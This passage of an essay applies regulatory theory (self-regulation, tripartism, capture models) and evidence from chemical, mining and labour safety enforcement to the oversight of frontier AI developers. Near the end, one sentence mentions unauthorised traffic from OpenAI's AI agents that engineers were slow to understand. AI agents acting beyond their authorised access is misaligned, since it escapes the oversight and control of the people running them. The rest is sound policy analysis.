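AI companies have made safety promises for only a few years, but the chemical industry has a longer record of self-regulation. In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the industry's reputation collapsed. The American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme with codes of practice on subjects such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. Members had to adopt the codes, but in its early years the programme had no explicit sanctions for those that did not meet them.

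In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care improved faster than other chemical firms. They used the emissions that American factories must report to the government, weighted by toxicity, from 1987 to 1996. Larger plants tend to pollute more, so King and Lenox compared each plant's emissions with an estimate based on its size and line of business.

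Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. Firms that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to belong. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a poor performer can benefit from the programme's reputation without improving its own performance. Firms were not randomly assigned to the programme, so some other difference between members and non-members could explain part of the result.

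Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, which corrected for the kinds of firm that joined, also found that membership raised pollution. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership cut accidents by about two-thirds. One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while steady pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, AI developers' promises are likely to be more reliable when a failure would hurt the developer itself than when it would hurt only other people.

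### The threat behind the promise

Responsive regulation predicts these results. Besides the pyramid of sanctions for individual firms, Ayres and Braithwaite describe one for whole industries. The government first invites an industry to regulate itself. If companies abuse that freedom, the government moves to "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules and the state enforces them. Ordinary regulation with penalties comes next. The theory favours trying self-regulation first because it is cheap and flexible, but companies have a reason to make it work only if they believe that something harsher will follow if it fails.

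Without that threat, the honest company is at a disadvantage. Suppose two developers promise three months of safety testing before each release, and one secretly stops after three weeks. The one that stops early reaches customers first, and the other has to cut its own testing or lose business. A credible penalty gives both more reason to keep their promise. The White House commitments had little enforcement behind them. The companies agreed to follow them until regulation arrived, but there was no system for monitoring compliance, and the government later rescinded the executive order on AI that had accompanied them.

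Recent events in AI fit the theory. As legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks, according to the AI Safety Index. California's SB 53, which makes large developers follow the frameworks they write, is close to enforced self-regulation. The pledges to pause, which no law required, became weaker. Competition intensified over the same period and may explain some of the weakening, so the evidence is only suggestive.

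Defenders can reply that private parties, as well as the state, can threaten developers with consequences. Brundage, in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, suggests that insurers could charge careless developers more, corporate customers could insist on safety standards, and investors could examine a company's practices before lending it money. Brundage would still prefer governments to set standards and fine violators, with private pressure as a supplement. Voluntary promises can also become a basis for law, as they did when legislators took up the safety framework. On this view, even a broken promise is useful, because lawmakers can learn from it which promises need a penalty.

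The private threats work best against risks that buyers and insurers can see and price. A bank will avoid a model that leaks its customers' data. It has much less reason to ask whether the same model could help a stranger make a weapon, or whether the developer has taken too little care with a more powerful system that it uses only internally.

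## The case for a third party

A safety promise is worth more when a regulator is ready to punish whoever breaks it. But companies can win the regulator over, and then neither the promise nor the law constrains them much. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a third party can prevent this without losing the benefits of cooperation. They make the case first with game theory and then with a theory of democratic power.

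### Why cooperation and capture grow together

Repeated contact lets people learn whom they can trust, which can make bribery easier. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that police corruption is most likely in squads that deal with the same lawbreakers year after year, such as squads policing prostitution, illegal gambling and organised drug dealing. By contrast, a detective seldom meets the same burglar often enough to strike a corrupt bargain.

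Discretion can similarly do both good and harm. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, describes a California manufacturer that had to install a scrubber, a device that cleans exhaust gases. The company convinced the local air pollution agency that switching to a thicker oil would cut emissions by more, and saved millions of dollars. Strict rules would prevent officials from accepting better solutions like this one, but also from accepting worse ones from friends.

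Too much leniency seems to be the more common fault among regulators. According to *Tripartism*, a third of the 96 Australian agencies that Braithwaite and Grabosky studied had not prosecuted anyone in three years. Some may not have needed to, but Ayres and Braithwaite think the main problem is that regulators fail to punish cheats. They designed the third party to address this problem.

### Scholz's pollution game

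Scholz models regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. The firm can comply with the purpose of the law or evade it, and the agency can enforce flexibly or insist on every rule.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency insists on every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons removed, firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed, firm pays $4 million |
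| Firm evades | 50 tons removed, firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed, firm pays $3 million |

Two of these outcomes come from real California cases, though the figures are only illustrative. The cases concerned hydrocarbons, which Ayres and Braithwaite changed to sulphur in their retelling. In one district, the agency accepted changes to production that worked better than a scrubber and cost less. In another, the firm fought for years, then installed the smallest legal scrubber and ran it as inefficiently as it could. The other two are hypothetical. A firm might deceive a trusting agency, or an agency might let a firm pay for new methods and then demand the scrubber as well.

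If a firm and an agency meet only once, neither cooperates. Whatever the other side does, the firm saves $1 million by evading, and the agency removes 25 more tons by insisting on every rule. Together they remove 75 tons for $3 million. Cooperating would have removed 100 tons for $2 million.

Repeated meetings can change this. Under tit-for-tat, the agency is flexible until the firm evades, then strict until the firm complies again. A firm that starts evading and never stops saves $1 million in the first round but pays an extra $1 million in every later round. The discount parameter, δ, is how much a dollar in the next round is worth today, allowing for interest and the chance that there won't be a next round. The later losses are worth δ/(1 − δ) million dollars today, so evasion loses money if δ is more than one half. The same threshold applies to a firm that alternates between evading and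 complying, and to an agency tempted to exploit an honest firm.

In game theory, T is the temptation payoff for exploiting a player who cooperates, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment when both defect, and S is the "sucker" payoff for being exploited. According to *Tripartism*, which follows the political scientist Robert Axelrod, tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation only if δ is greater than both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). Neither side needs goodwill, as long as both expect to meet again and care enough about those future meetings.

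### Three kinds of capture

Ayres and Braithwaite represent capture as a weight, *a*, that the agency gives to the firm's interests. The captured agency's payoff is (1 − *a*) times its original payoff plus *a* times the firm's. The agency considers only the public benefit of enforcement when *a* is zero, and only the firm's interests when *a* is one. To simplify the algebra, Ayres and Braithwaite express both sides' payoffs in money and assume the payoffs are symmetric.

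Capture changes how the agency responds to a cheat. When the firm cheats and the agency lets it, the agency gets S and the firm gets T, so the captured agency's payoff is (1 − *a*)S + *a*T. It will tolerate the cheating once this exceeds P, which happens when

*a* > (P − S)/(T − S).

Capture also changes how the agency treats an honest firm. Exploiting one used to be worth T to the agency. Now it is worth only (1 − *a*)T + *a*S, because the agency cares about the harm to the firm. The agency will stop doing it once this falls below R, which happens when

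*a* > (T − R)/(T − S).

For example, let T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0. The agency stops exploiting honest firms at a weight of 0.2 and starts tolerating cheating at 0.6. At 0.4, it treats honest firms fairly and still punishes dishonest ones. Above 0.6, firms will cheat because the agency won't punish them.

These thresholds produce three kinds of capture:

- Inefficient capture replaces mutual cooperation with tolerated cheating. In the example, the two sides' combined payoff falls from 8 to 5.
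- Zero-sum capture replaces mutual hostility with tolerated cheating. The firm gains 2 and the public loses 3, so the total falls from 6 to 5. With other numbers the total could rise, but cheats would still gain an unfair advantage over honest firms.
- Efficient capture replaces mutual hostility with mutual cooperation, and the total rises from 6 to 8.

Efficient capture is beneficial because the agency's original payoff left out the firm's costs, which are also costs to society. An agency with a weight of one half would value both sides equally, and most people would call it reasonable rather than captured.

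The range in which sympathy does only good can be narrow. If removing 25 tons of pollution is worth $1 million, the payoffs in Scholz's table are symmetric and both thresholds are one third, so an agency sympathetic enough to be fair to honest firms would also be lenient with cheats. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want regulators to develop a professional culture that disapproves of inspectors who harass honest firms and of those who let cheats go.

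### How many groups it takes

Suppose N public interest groups also have the right to enforce the law, each with the same payoffs as an uncaptured agency. Any of them can take the firm to court, so a firm that wants to cheat safely must capture the agency and every group. If each costs 0.5 to capture, the total cost is 0.5(N + 1). The benefit of cheating does not depend on N. It is T − P = 2 if the firm and agency were previously hostile, and T − R = 1 if they were cooperating.

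| Groups able to sue | Cost of capturing everyone | Net gain if previously hostile | Net gain if previously cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0 | −1.0 |

One group is therefore enough to protect a cooperative relationship between firm and agency, and three are enough to make capture unprofitable even when relations are hostile. This supports letting many groups sue more than it supports giving one group a seat in the negotiations. In Ayres and Braithwaite's basic model, only one group joins the negotiations. If only that group could sue, a firm on hostile terms with the agency would still gain 1 by capturing both the agency and the group.

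### Watching the regulator and the watchdogs

A third party can also influence the regulator directly. Axelrod called a norm of punishing people who fail to punish others a "metanorm", and in his simulations metanorms made stable compliance much more likely. A group that learns an inspector has ignored a serious violation can complain to the inspector's superiors, go to the press or bring the case itself, so an inspector who expects this has a reason to act on the violation first.

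The group's presence can even help the inspector stay on good terms with the firm, because the inspector can explain that if the agency doesn't impose a penalty, the group will go to court and everyone will face a longer fight. According to Ayres and Braithwaite, some regulators already do something like this by leaking information to groups they know will press them to act.

Someone must also watch the groups. Ayres and Braithwaite rely on contestability, an idea from the economics of competition, rather than on another layer of watchdogs, who would need watching too. The only airline on a route may keep fares low if a rival could easily start flying there. In the same way, the threat of replacement may keep a group's leaders honest. A firm that bribed all the existing leaders would create an opening for new ones, whom it would also have to bribe.

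One of the two authors saw a mild version of this while running the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations in the early 1980s. The federation had the resources to sit on only about 50 standards committees at a time. It sometimes declined a seat but asked for the drafts and minutes, so the committee knew the federation might join later.

The comparison with markets offers limited reassurance. *Tripartism* concedes that few markets are contestable, and that several studies of American air routes rejected the predictions of contestability theory. A new watchdog also needs money, staff and information, and the firm may already have profited from cheating by the time the watchdog has them.

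### Groups that prefer a fight

Ayres and Braithwaite describe four types of group. A rational group follows tit-for-tat and sues only when the firm has cheated and the agency has let it do so. A captured group behaves like a captured agency. A tempted group exploits honest firms because it gains by doing so. A zealous group fights firms even when it would achieve more by cooperating.

Their main worry is the zealous group. Campaigning may attract combative people, and an environmental group that thrives on conflict may lose donations if it becomes conciliatory. Some leaders use a group to advance a political party or their own careers. In a later study, Scholz found that labour involvement was associated with less effective safety enforcement in American states, though the cause is disputed.

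They reply that shutting groups out makes them more zealous. A group that cannot tell whether the firm is cheating cannot follow tit-for-tat. If it thinks the firm is honest with probability *p*, its average payoff in the example is 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*) from confrontation and 4*p* from cooperation. Confrontation is better for every value of *p*. Even a group that is 90% sure the firm is honest expects 4.8 from confrontation and 3.6 from cooperation.

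This calculation proves less than it seems to, because in a single round confrontation is also the better choice for a fully informed group, as in any prisoner's dilemma. Information matters when the game is repeated, because the group can then use it to reward honesty and punish cheating. An uninformed group will sometimes sue honest firms and overlook dishonest ones, and both mistakes weaken firms' incentive to be honest.

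The political part of the reply is stronger. Leaders with no influence over decisions can offer their members little except symbolic victories, such as a new law that nobody enforces. Joel Rogers, whom *Tripartism* cites, says that people without other power stand on their rights "because they have nothing else to stand on". A group that expects to negotiate again next year has more to lose from a pointless lawsuit. This suggests that legislators who grant groups the right to sue should also give them information and a seat in negotiations.

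A zealous group would still have to persuade a judge, often against evidence from both the firm and the agency. That protects firms from losing weak cases, but not from the cost and delay of defending them.

### The argument from power

Ayres and Braithwaite's second argument starts from inequality, whereas the game treats the agency and the firm as equals. The costs of regulation fall on a few companies with strong reasons to resist it, while the benefits go to millions of people, few of whom will ever attend a meeting about it. Voters may get a law passed and then lose much of its benefit when officials apply it out of public view.

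Ayres and Braithwaite argue that adding a third party to negotiations between a regulator and a firm brings the result closer to what legislators intended. Suppose the law requires 100 safety checks a year, the firm wants 80 and the agency wants the full 100. They might settle on 90. If a group joins and demands 120, the average of the three positions is 100. That average would be further from the law than 90 only if the group demanded more than 150. Ayres and Braithwaite think such extreme demands are unlikely to prevail, partly because companies can appeal to the courts if a regulator asks for more than the law requires. However, real negotiations don't simply average the parties' positions, and a group with two employees won't have a third of the influence.

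One argument for a third party is that people exposed to a risk should have a part in decisions about it, even if the outcome stays the same. Its proponents call this argument republican, after a political tradition that values active citizenship and civic virtue. It doesn't require mass participation. Most workers will never read the safety report on the notice board, but it may be enough if one of them reads it and complains loudly.

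Power can also lead to trust. A manager has much more reason to win the confidence of a safety representative who can stop production than that of an ordinary worker. Once the two are talking, the representative may suggest a cheaper solution or notice when an agreed one has failed. If a nursing home promises its inspector that meals will no longer arrive cold, the residents can check every day, while the inspector returns only once a year.

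The republican argument also corrects an odd result of the game. If a regulator took a bribe to stop harassing an honest firm, that would be efficient capture under the game's definitions, and therefore an improvement. Ayres and Braithwaite reject that conclusion because the official acted for an unacceptable reason, whatever the effect.

### Weak points in the model

The claim that three groups are enough assumes that each is as hard to capture as the agency. Ayres and Braithwaite think some would be harder, since no sensible company would try to bribe someone like the American consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. But a small group that is nearly bankrupt could be much easier to capture. If each group cost only 0.1 to capture, it would take fifteen groups instead of three to make capture unprofitable.

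The groups must also be independent of one another. If they all rely on the same donor, a company can capture the agency and the donor for a total of 1, however many groups there are, and still gain 2 by cheating. Groups that could never detect a violation or afford a lawsuit don't count towards the total either.

More watchdogs can also prevent good bargains, because any group with the right to sue can disrupt cooperation between an honest firm and a flexible agency. The firm would also have to win every group's sympathy, which makes efficient capture harder. Ayres and Braithwaite hope that groups will adopt the same culture of reasonableness as regulators, but they admit that there is evidence of such restraint so far only among regulators.

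Firms may not need to spend anything to capture a regulator. Officials may be lenient because they dislike conflict, or because they already believe that what is good for business is good for the country. Adding a civil society group as a third party helps when officials dislike conflict, since leniency will now cause conflict with the group. It helps less with officials' beliefs about business if the group's leaders share them.

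*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a 1993 article in *Critical Review*, raised a broader objection. It argues that Ayres and Braithwaite do not take the subtle and varied influence of interest groups seriously enough, so their proposals are unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare. The game does leave out much of this influence. In it, a group can enforce the law or sell out, but a group can also harm the public by faithfully serving its own members. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves give the example of Australian car makers and their unions, who jointly secured high tariffs that protected an inefficient industry at the expense of car buyers.

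The best reply is that interest groups already influence regulators, often in private. Tripartism would bring some of that influence into the open and tie it to a law that legislators have passed. A union that sues under a safety law has to prove a violation, whatever its motives. The reply is less convincing for negotiations, where a group could give up a public benefit in return for a private one without a judge knowing, so other groups would need to see the terms. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that groups may realistically become "credible watchdogs" rather than equal partners.

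### A regulator facing a handful of developers

In frontier AI, the same officials will deal repeatedly with a few companies, and both sides recruit from a small pool of experts. These conditions foster both cooperation and regulatory capture. If California's attorney general became too sympathetic to a developer, nobody else could seek civil penalties under SB 53.

The stakes for the two sides are also far from symmetric. *Tripartism* gives a version of the model for unequal payoffs, from which it follows that a captured agency will tolerate cheating when

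*a* > D/(D + G),

where D is the public's loss if the agency does not retaliate and G is the firm's gain from escaping punishment. In the earlier example D is 3 and G is 2, which gives 0.6 again. If officials think that leniency risks a disaster costing 98, the threshold rises to 0.98, and only an almost completely captured agency would tolerate the cheating. If they think the loss is only 3 and the developer stands to gain 27, it falls to 0.1.

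The regulator's estimate of the danger therefore matters as much as its sympathies, and developers supply much of the evidence for that estimate. If a company can convince officials that a safety test it skipped was unnecessary, it doesn't need them to care about its profits. The game leaves out this influence because it assumes that everyone knows the payoffs. A group with access to the regulator's information could have its own experts examine the evidence, but it would not see the worst results if the developer had withheld them from the regulator.

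A short time horizon also weakens tit-for-tat. A developer that expects its next model to determine who leads the industry may not care much about the regulator's goodwill in five years. A third party can't lengthen that time horizon, though it can make punishment more likely.

Several developers might also want the same leniency and share the cost of obtaining it. Five companies that each stood to gain 2 could together spend up to 10 on capture, so it would take nineteen groups to deter them. But competition could also make capture harder, because a company that pays for careful testing has a reason to expose a rival that doesn't. *Tripartism* suggests that when a government regulates only an industry's dominant firm, the firm's competitors may be the best guards against capture.

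The third party may also have commercial reasons to obstruct AI, like the professions whose lobbying worries Ball. An association of lawyers with the right to sue might use a safety law to delay a model that drafts contracts cheaply. A narrowly written law would leave much less room for this than a vague one, because the association would have to show that the developer had broken a specific safety duty.

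### Proposals for a counterweight in AI

Braithwaite (2005) argues in *Responsive regulation and developing economics* that the state should check abuses of power in self-regulation, and that NGOs and social movements should check both the state and self-regulation. Several recent works on AI also propose civil society as a counterweight, though they differ on what powers it needs.

Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), in *Civil Society*, borrow from game theory the idea that adding players can move a game out of a bad equilibrium. They fear that governments competing for economic growth will side with AI companies. Their remedies include alliances between civil society and sympathetic regulators, and lasting funding to keep groups independent. But a new player changes an equilibrium only if it can alter what the others gain or lose. Two public consultations before the Paris AI summit of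 February 2025 drew more than 11,000 contributions, but the United States and Britain still refused to sign the final declaration, and the contributors had no way to penalise them for it.

*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, a RAND study by Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), used interviews and five tabletop exercises to look for actions that are possible under existing law. It concludes that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI in time. Unions and community organisations could provide credible information about AI and help workers change jobs, while large customers and insurers could reward safer developers. These measures need no new legislation, so they could start sooner than tripartism, but they also wouldn't give anyone a new power to enforce the law.

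Cohen and Suzor (2024) come closest to Ayres and Braithwaite. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, they argue that the public must be able to challenge developers' decisions as well as be consulted about them. Anthropic, for example, consulted the public by recruiting 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude. In exercises like this, the company generally chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. Cohen and Suzor think effective challenges require groups that can organise, power divided among several bodies, and independent sources of information.

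Cohen and Suzor find that civil society groups now have few formal ways to challenge AI companies. Appeals procedures mostly handle individual complaints, and in some countries plaintiffs must show a concrete injury, which makes it hard to sue before harm occurs. Groups often have to rely on personal contacts or public scandal. They want several routes available because groups can combine them. For example, Australians exposed "robodebt", an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare payments, through direct complaints, a whistleblower, press coverage, class actions and official inquiries.

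Cohen and Suzor suggest, among other reforms, letting public interest groups enforce the terms of government AI contracts. They also warn that wider standing to sue will achieve little unless the law sets limits that a court can apply. For instance, if California let groups sue under SB 53, many of the rules they could enforce would be ones the developer wrote for itself.

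## Evidence from labour regulation

Governments have come closest to trying tripartism in workplace safety, from which Ayres and Braithwaite took their simplest example. Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, reports that 117 countries had laws on joint safety committees of workers and managers by 2015.

Few of these laws go as far as tripartism. American workers can request an inspection and have a representative accompany the inspector, but they can't sue their employer under the federal safety law if the government declines to act. Most of the evidence is therefore about access to information and participation in inspections, with very little about the right to enforce the law.

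### More inspections where workers have a union

*Enforcing OSHA* (Weil, 1991) compared union and non-union factories in 1985 using records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency. OSHA was more likely to inspect union factories, and a labour representative was more likely to take part in the inspection. Inspectors also cited more violations at union factories and imposed higher penalties. *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace Safety Enforcement* (Sojourner and Yang) describes all these differences as large.

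The main weakness of this comparison is that union factories may differ from others in ways that attract inspectors. Workers in a dangerous plant, for example, have more reason to form a union. Sojourner and Yang addressed this by comparing workplaces where a union narrowly won a vote to represent the workers with workplaces where it narrowly lost. A plant where 51% voted for the union should otherwise be much like one where 49% did. Winning the vote led to more inspections, more of them with a labour representative present, and more violations cited and penalties imposed. The result may not hold where the vote was lopsided, but it is good evidence that unions cause stricter enforcement.

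In a later talk, Weil gave two reasons why union members use their legal rights more than non-union workers do. The union protects workers who complain, and it can act on their behalf. A worker who reports a blocked fire exit without a union's help risks losing the job, and may not know which rule the employer has broken.

Oregon provided a test of whether legal rights are enough without a union. In 1991 the state began to require safety committees in both union and non-union workplaces. *Are Mandated Health and Safety Committees Substitutes for or Supplements to Labor Unions?* (Weil, 1999) compared inspection records for the two years before and after. Enforcement became considerably stronger in union workplaces but only slightly stronger in the others. Another change in Oregon at the same time could explain this difference only if it strengthened enforcement more in union workplaces. The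 result supports Ayres and Braithwaite's warning that rights achieve little for people without an organisation to support them.

None of this shows that workers were safer, and violation counts are a poor measure of safety. Safety+Health's *Report links construction unions to safer worksites* describes an analysis of more than 37,000 inspections of American construction sites in 2019. Inspectors were 19% less likely to cite union sites and found 34% fewer violations per visit, the opposite of the pattern in Weil's factories. Union sites may have been safer, but if unions also bring in inspectors over smaller problems, the average visit would find fewer violations even at an equally dangerous site.

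### Fewer deaths in union coal mines

The best evidence on injuries comes from American coal mines, where the union had unusually strong powers. By the 1980s the United Mine Workers of America had a safety committee at each mine. Members could inspect the mine themselves, accompany federal inspectors, attend the meetings before and after a visit, and follow the company's appeals. In extreme cases they could shut down a hazardous section of the mine, a power that came from the union's contract with the coal operators rather than the safety law.

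Early studies nevertheless found more injuries at union mines. One of them, by Appleton and Baker, covered 213 mines in Kentucky and Virginia in 1978. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, suspected that part of the difference was due to reporting. Non-union miners with sore backs may be less willing than union miners to file a claim, for fear of the boss. Deaths are harder to hide, so differences in reporting should affect fatality counts less.

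Morantz therefore grouped injuries by how easily they could be left out of the records. Her data covered 2,635 underground mines from 1993 to 2010, and she adjusted for factors such as each mine's size, age, productivity and past penalties.

| Type of injury | Risk of under-reporting | Union mines compared with similar non-union mines |
|---|---|---|
| Non-traumatic, such as strain from repeated movements | Highest | 35% more |
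| All injuries | High | 15% more |
| Traumatic, such as fractures, burns and amputations | Low | 24% fewer |
| Deaths | Lowest | 65% fewer |

One would expect this pattern if union mines were safer and also reported a larger share of their minor injuries. The estimated reduction in deaths is imprecise because only 75 deaths occurred in union mines over the whole period. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 83%.

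The benefit also varied with mine size and over time. Among the largest quarter of mines, union mines had about 30% fewer traumatic injuries than non-union mines, but Morantz found no clear difference among the smaller half. She suggests that unions in small mines may struggle to run an active committee or to send someone on every inspection. The gap in traumatic injuries was small until the late 1990s, nearly thirty years after the federal mine safety law of 1969. The union may have needed that time to learn the regulator's procedures.

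The study's main weakness is that unionisation was not random. Morantz could not learn much from mines that gained or lost a union, because only 6% did so and about half of those went through a major disruption around the same time. Most researchers think dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, in which case her figures understate the safety benefit of unions. But companies that neglect safety might also be good at keeping unions out, in which case her figures would overstate it. She also lacked data on each mine's pay and its miners' ages and experience.

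### Safety committees in Britain and California

British evidence points the same way. In *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (1995), Barry Reilly, Pierella Paci and Peter Holl used a 1990 survey to compare ways of managing safety in several hundred factories. Factories where unions chose all the workers' representatives on a joint safety committee had about half the injury rate of those where management decided alone, a difference of almost six injuries per 1,000 employees. But the data cover a single year, and managers who accept a union committee may already take safety more seriously. Morantz notes that most studies of unions in other industries have found no statistically significant reduction in accidents. Many of those studies could not separate differences in safety from differences in reporting, so they are weak evidence against an effect.

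California went further in an experiment that Joseph Rees describes in *Reforming the Workplace* (1988). At a handful of large construction sites, the state stopped making routine inspections and let committees of workers and managers inspect the sites and handle complaints. The state could still step in if a committee failed. Accident rates were lower than at comparable projects, but the state had chosen contractors with good safety records and sites with strong unions, so the sites might have done well under ordinary inspection too. The experiment suggests that a capable committee can replace some inspections at a good company, but tripartism is meant for the harder case, in which the company is cheating and the inspector lets it.

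### Bangladesh after Rana Plaza

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing 1,134 garment workers. The state had done little to enforce its safety laws, and few workers had a union. Western clothing brands responded with two private schemes, only one of which gave unions power over the brands.

European brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a contract with an initial term of five years. It worked as follows:

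1. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on the steering committee, under a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization.
2. Independent engineers inspected the factories that supplied the brands.
3. The Accord published each factory's inspection results and its progress on repairs.
4. Brands had to make sure that factories could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make them.
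5. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration, and a court could enforce the award.

The unions used this last power in 2016, when they brought two cases against brands that they accused of failing to get factories repaired in time. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs.

The unions thus had all three powers in Ayres and Braithwaite's definition, although they enforced a contract instead of a statute. The arrangement depended on the pressure that unions could put on brands, which needed to repair their reputations after a widely publicised disaster, and that brands could put on factories, which needed orders. Brands would have been much harder to persuade to sign before the deaths.

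Several American retailers refused to join because, according to Boudreau, they objected to the unions' involvement and to binding arbitration. They formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a coalition of 29 companies that inspected factories and threatened to stop buying from those that did not comply. It suspended 179 factories in five and a half years, so a scheme without union enforcement could still impose serious penalties on suppliers. However, no outside party could penalise the retailers themselves. Because companies chose which scheme to join, simply comparing the two schemes' results could not show how much the unions added.

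The Alliance made possible the only randomised experiment on worker safety committees. Since 2013 Bangladesh had required committees with equal numbers of workers and managers, but the government rarely enforced the rule. Boudreau worked with the Alliance in 2017 and 2018 to enforce it at 41 randomly chosen factories, while 43 others waited their turn. The 84 factories employed nearly 92,000 people. The Alliance trained committee members, approved each committee's plan of activities and spent six months checking that the factory carried it out.

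The committees met more often and assessed more risks. Factories' scores on an index of safety conditions and awareness rose by 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move a factory from the 50th percentile to roughly the 56th. In the 62 factories with usable records, visits to factory clinics fell by about 15%. Official injury registers showed slightly more injuries, mostly minor ones, as expected from Morantz's results. Boudreau found no harm to wages or employment and could rule out all but a small loss of productivity.

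The benefits were small, and the safety advantage was no longer statistically significant a few months after the intensive checks ended. The experiment was also too small to measure effects on deaths or severe injuries. All the factories already had a committee, at least on paper, and the treatment combined a stronger committee with close attention from powerful customers. The experiment therefore shows that outside enforcement can make a worker committee useful, but not what the committee would achieve without that enforcement.

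Boudreau also found signs that the committees helped workers and managers share more information, such as longer meeting minutes with more decisions to act, but little evidence that they gave workers more bargaining power. The improvements were concentrated in well-managed factories. Badly managed ones did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. A third party may therefore help most at companies already willing and able to fix the problems they hear about.

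### When labour involvement goes with weaker enforcement

The main contrary finding comes from John Scholz, whose pollution game Ayres and Braithwaite had adapted. In a 1991 study of 34 American states, he found that safety enforcement was less effective where labour was more involved. One would expect this if zealous unions pressed inspectors to punish firms that would have cooperated.

Ayres and Braithwaite reply that weak enforcement may cause complaints rather than result from them. Workers complain when inspectors do a bad job, so a state with weak enforcement would have many complaints even if every complaint helped.

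The reply is plausible but incomplete, because complaints also depend on whether workers are able to make them. Sojourner and Yang describe a study by Smith, covering 1977 to 1979, which found that more unionised industries had more inspections prompted by workers' complaints. Some of the complaints in Scholz's states may therefore reflect strong unions rather than weak enforcement. With only 34 states, it is also hard to separate labour's influence from other differences between states such as Michigan and South Carolina. Data showing whether complaints rose before or after enforcement weakened would help decide between the two explanations.

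Scholz and Morantz could both be right. Suppose an agency has time for 100 inspections a year, and union members' complaints take up 60 of them. The union workplaces may become safer, while more dangerous non-union workplaces wait longer for an inspection. A study of individual workplaces would then find that unions help, and a study of whole states might find that they make enforcement less effective. Oregon's experience fits this explanation, since most of the extra enforcement went to workplaces that already had a union, but it isn't proof because Weil's comparison did not measure changes in injuries. The risk of leaving more dangerous workplaces waiting is greatest when an agency has to answer every complaint but receives no extra inspectors.

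### Partnerships with inspectors

A labour agency can reach workers without a union by seeking out organisations they already trust. Janice Fine calls this "co-enforcement" in *Enforcing Labor Standards in Partnership with Civil Society* (2017). San Francisco, for example, pays community groups to advise low-wage workers about their rights and help them bring complaints. A restaurant worker who is afraid to go to a government office may talk to a neighbour from one of these groups, and the neighbour may also know which employers keep false records.

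Matthew Amengual and Fine compared such partnerships in Argentina and the United States in *Co-enforcing Labor Standards* (2017). They argue that neither side can replace the other, because the state can demand records and impose penalties, while worker organisations have workers' trust and detailed knowledge of an industry. Their evidence is case studies, which can show how a partnership works but not how often one would succeed. Many of the American cases also concern unpaid wages, which are easier to detect than most safety hazards because a worker can check a payslip.

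Even letting an outsider watch an inspection is controversial in the United States. OSHA once let union representatives accompany inspectors at non-union sites, but it withdrew that policy under the first Trump administration after a business group sued (Haynes Boone, *OSHA's Union Walk Around Rule Rescinded by OSHA*).

 

OSHA's *Worker Walkaround Representative Designation Process* (2024) is a formal rule that again lets employees choose a representative from outside the company for a workplace inspection. The inspector must agree that there is good cause and that the person is reasonably necessary to the inspection. An interpreter or an expert on a particular machine might qualify. The representative can observe and help but gains no right to bring a case.

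The rule took effect on May 31, 2024, according to JD Supra's *OSHA's Controversial Walkaround Rule*. Business groups had already sued in a federal court in Texas. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber v. OSHA* (2024) argues that the rule would let union organisers, activists, plaintiffs' lawyers and competitors into private workplaces, and that some organisers have admitted wanting access to recruit members. The Chamber's case page lists the suit as pending, with its last filing in August 2024. Bloomberg Government's *States Caught in Crosshairs of Biden-Era Worker Inspection Suit* reported that manufacturers have also asked the second Trump administration to repeal the rule. Repeal was not among the 30 OSHA items that the law firm Orr & Reno (2026) listed from the government's July 2026 regulatory agenda.

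California, which runs its own safety agency, proposed a similar rule in February 2026. Under the proposal, employees could choose a colleague, a union or another third party, as Ortega explains in *Cal/OSHA's Proposed Walkaround Rule Welcomes Unions Into Private California Workplaces*.

### From the coal face to frontier AI

A coal miner is on site every day, can often see the hazard, and may die if nobody deals with it. Most people exposed to frontier AI may also be harmed, but they are not on site and usually cannot see the hazard. A hospital patient whose records are stolen with the help of an AI model, for example, had no chance to watch the developer test it. Some of the developer's employees did, but they are a tiny share of the people at risk.

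This difference matters because the Bangladeshi committees seem to have worked mainly by passing on what workers knew. Miners learn about conditions in a mine by working there, but a public interest group in frontier AI would need a legal right to obtain comparable information and hired experts to interpret it. Even being on site may not be enough, since OpenAI's engineers were slow to understand the unauthorised traffic from their AI agents.

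Members of an AI safety group may also lose interest or move on to another cause, whereas miners have an obvious reason to keep their safety committee going. The group's complaints could draw a small regulator towards the risks that most worry the group's donors, as union complaints may have drawn inspectors away from non-union workplaces.

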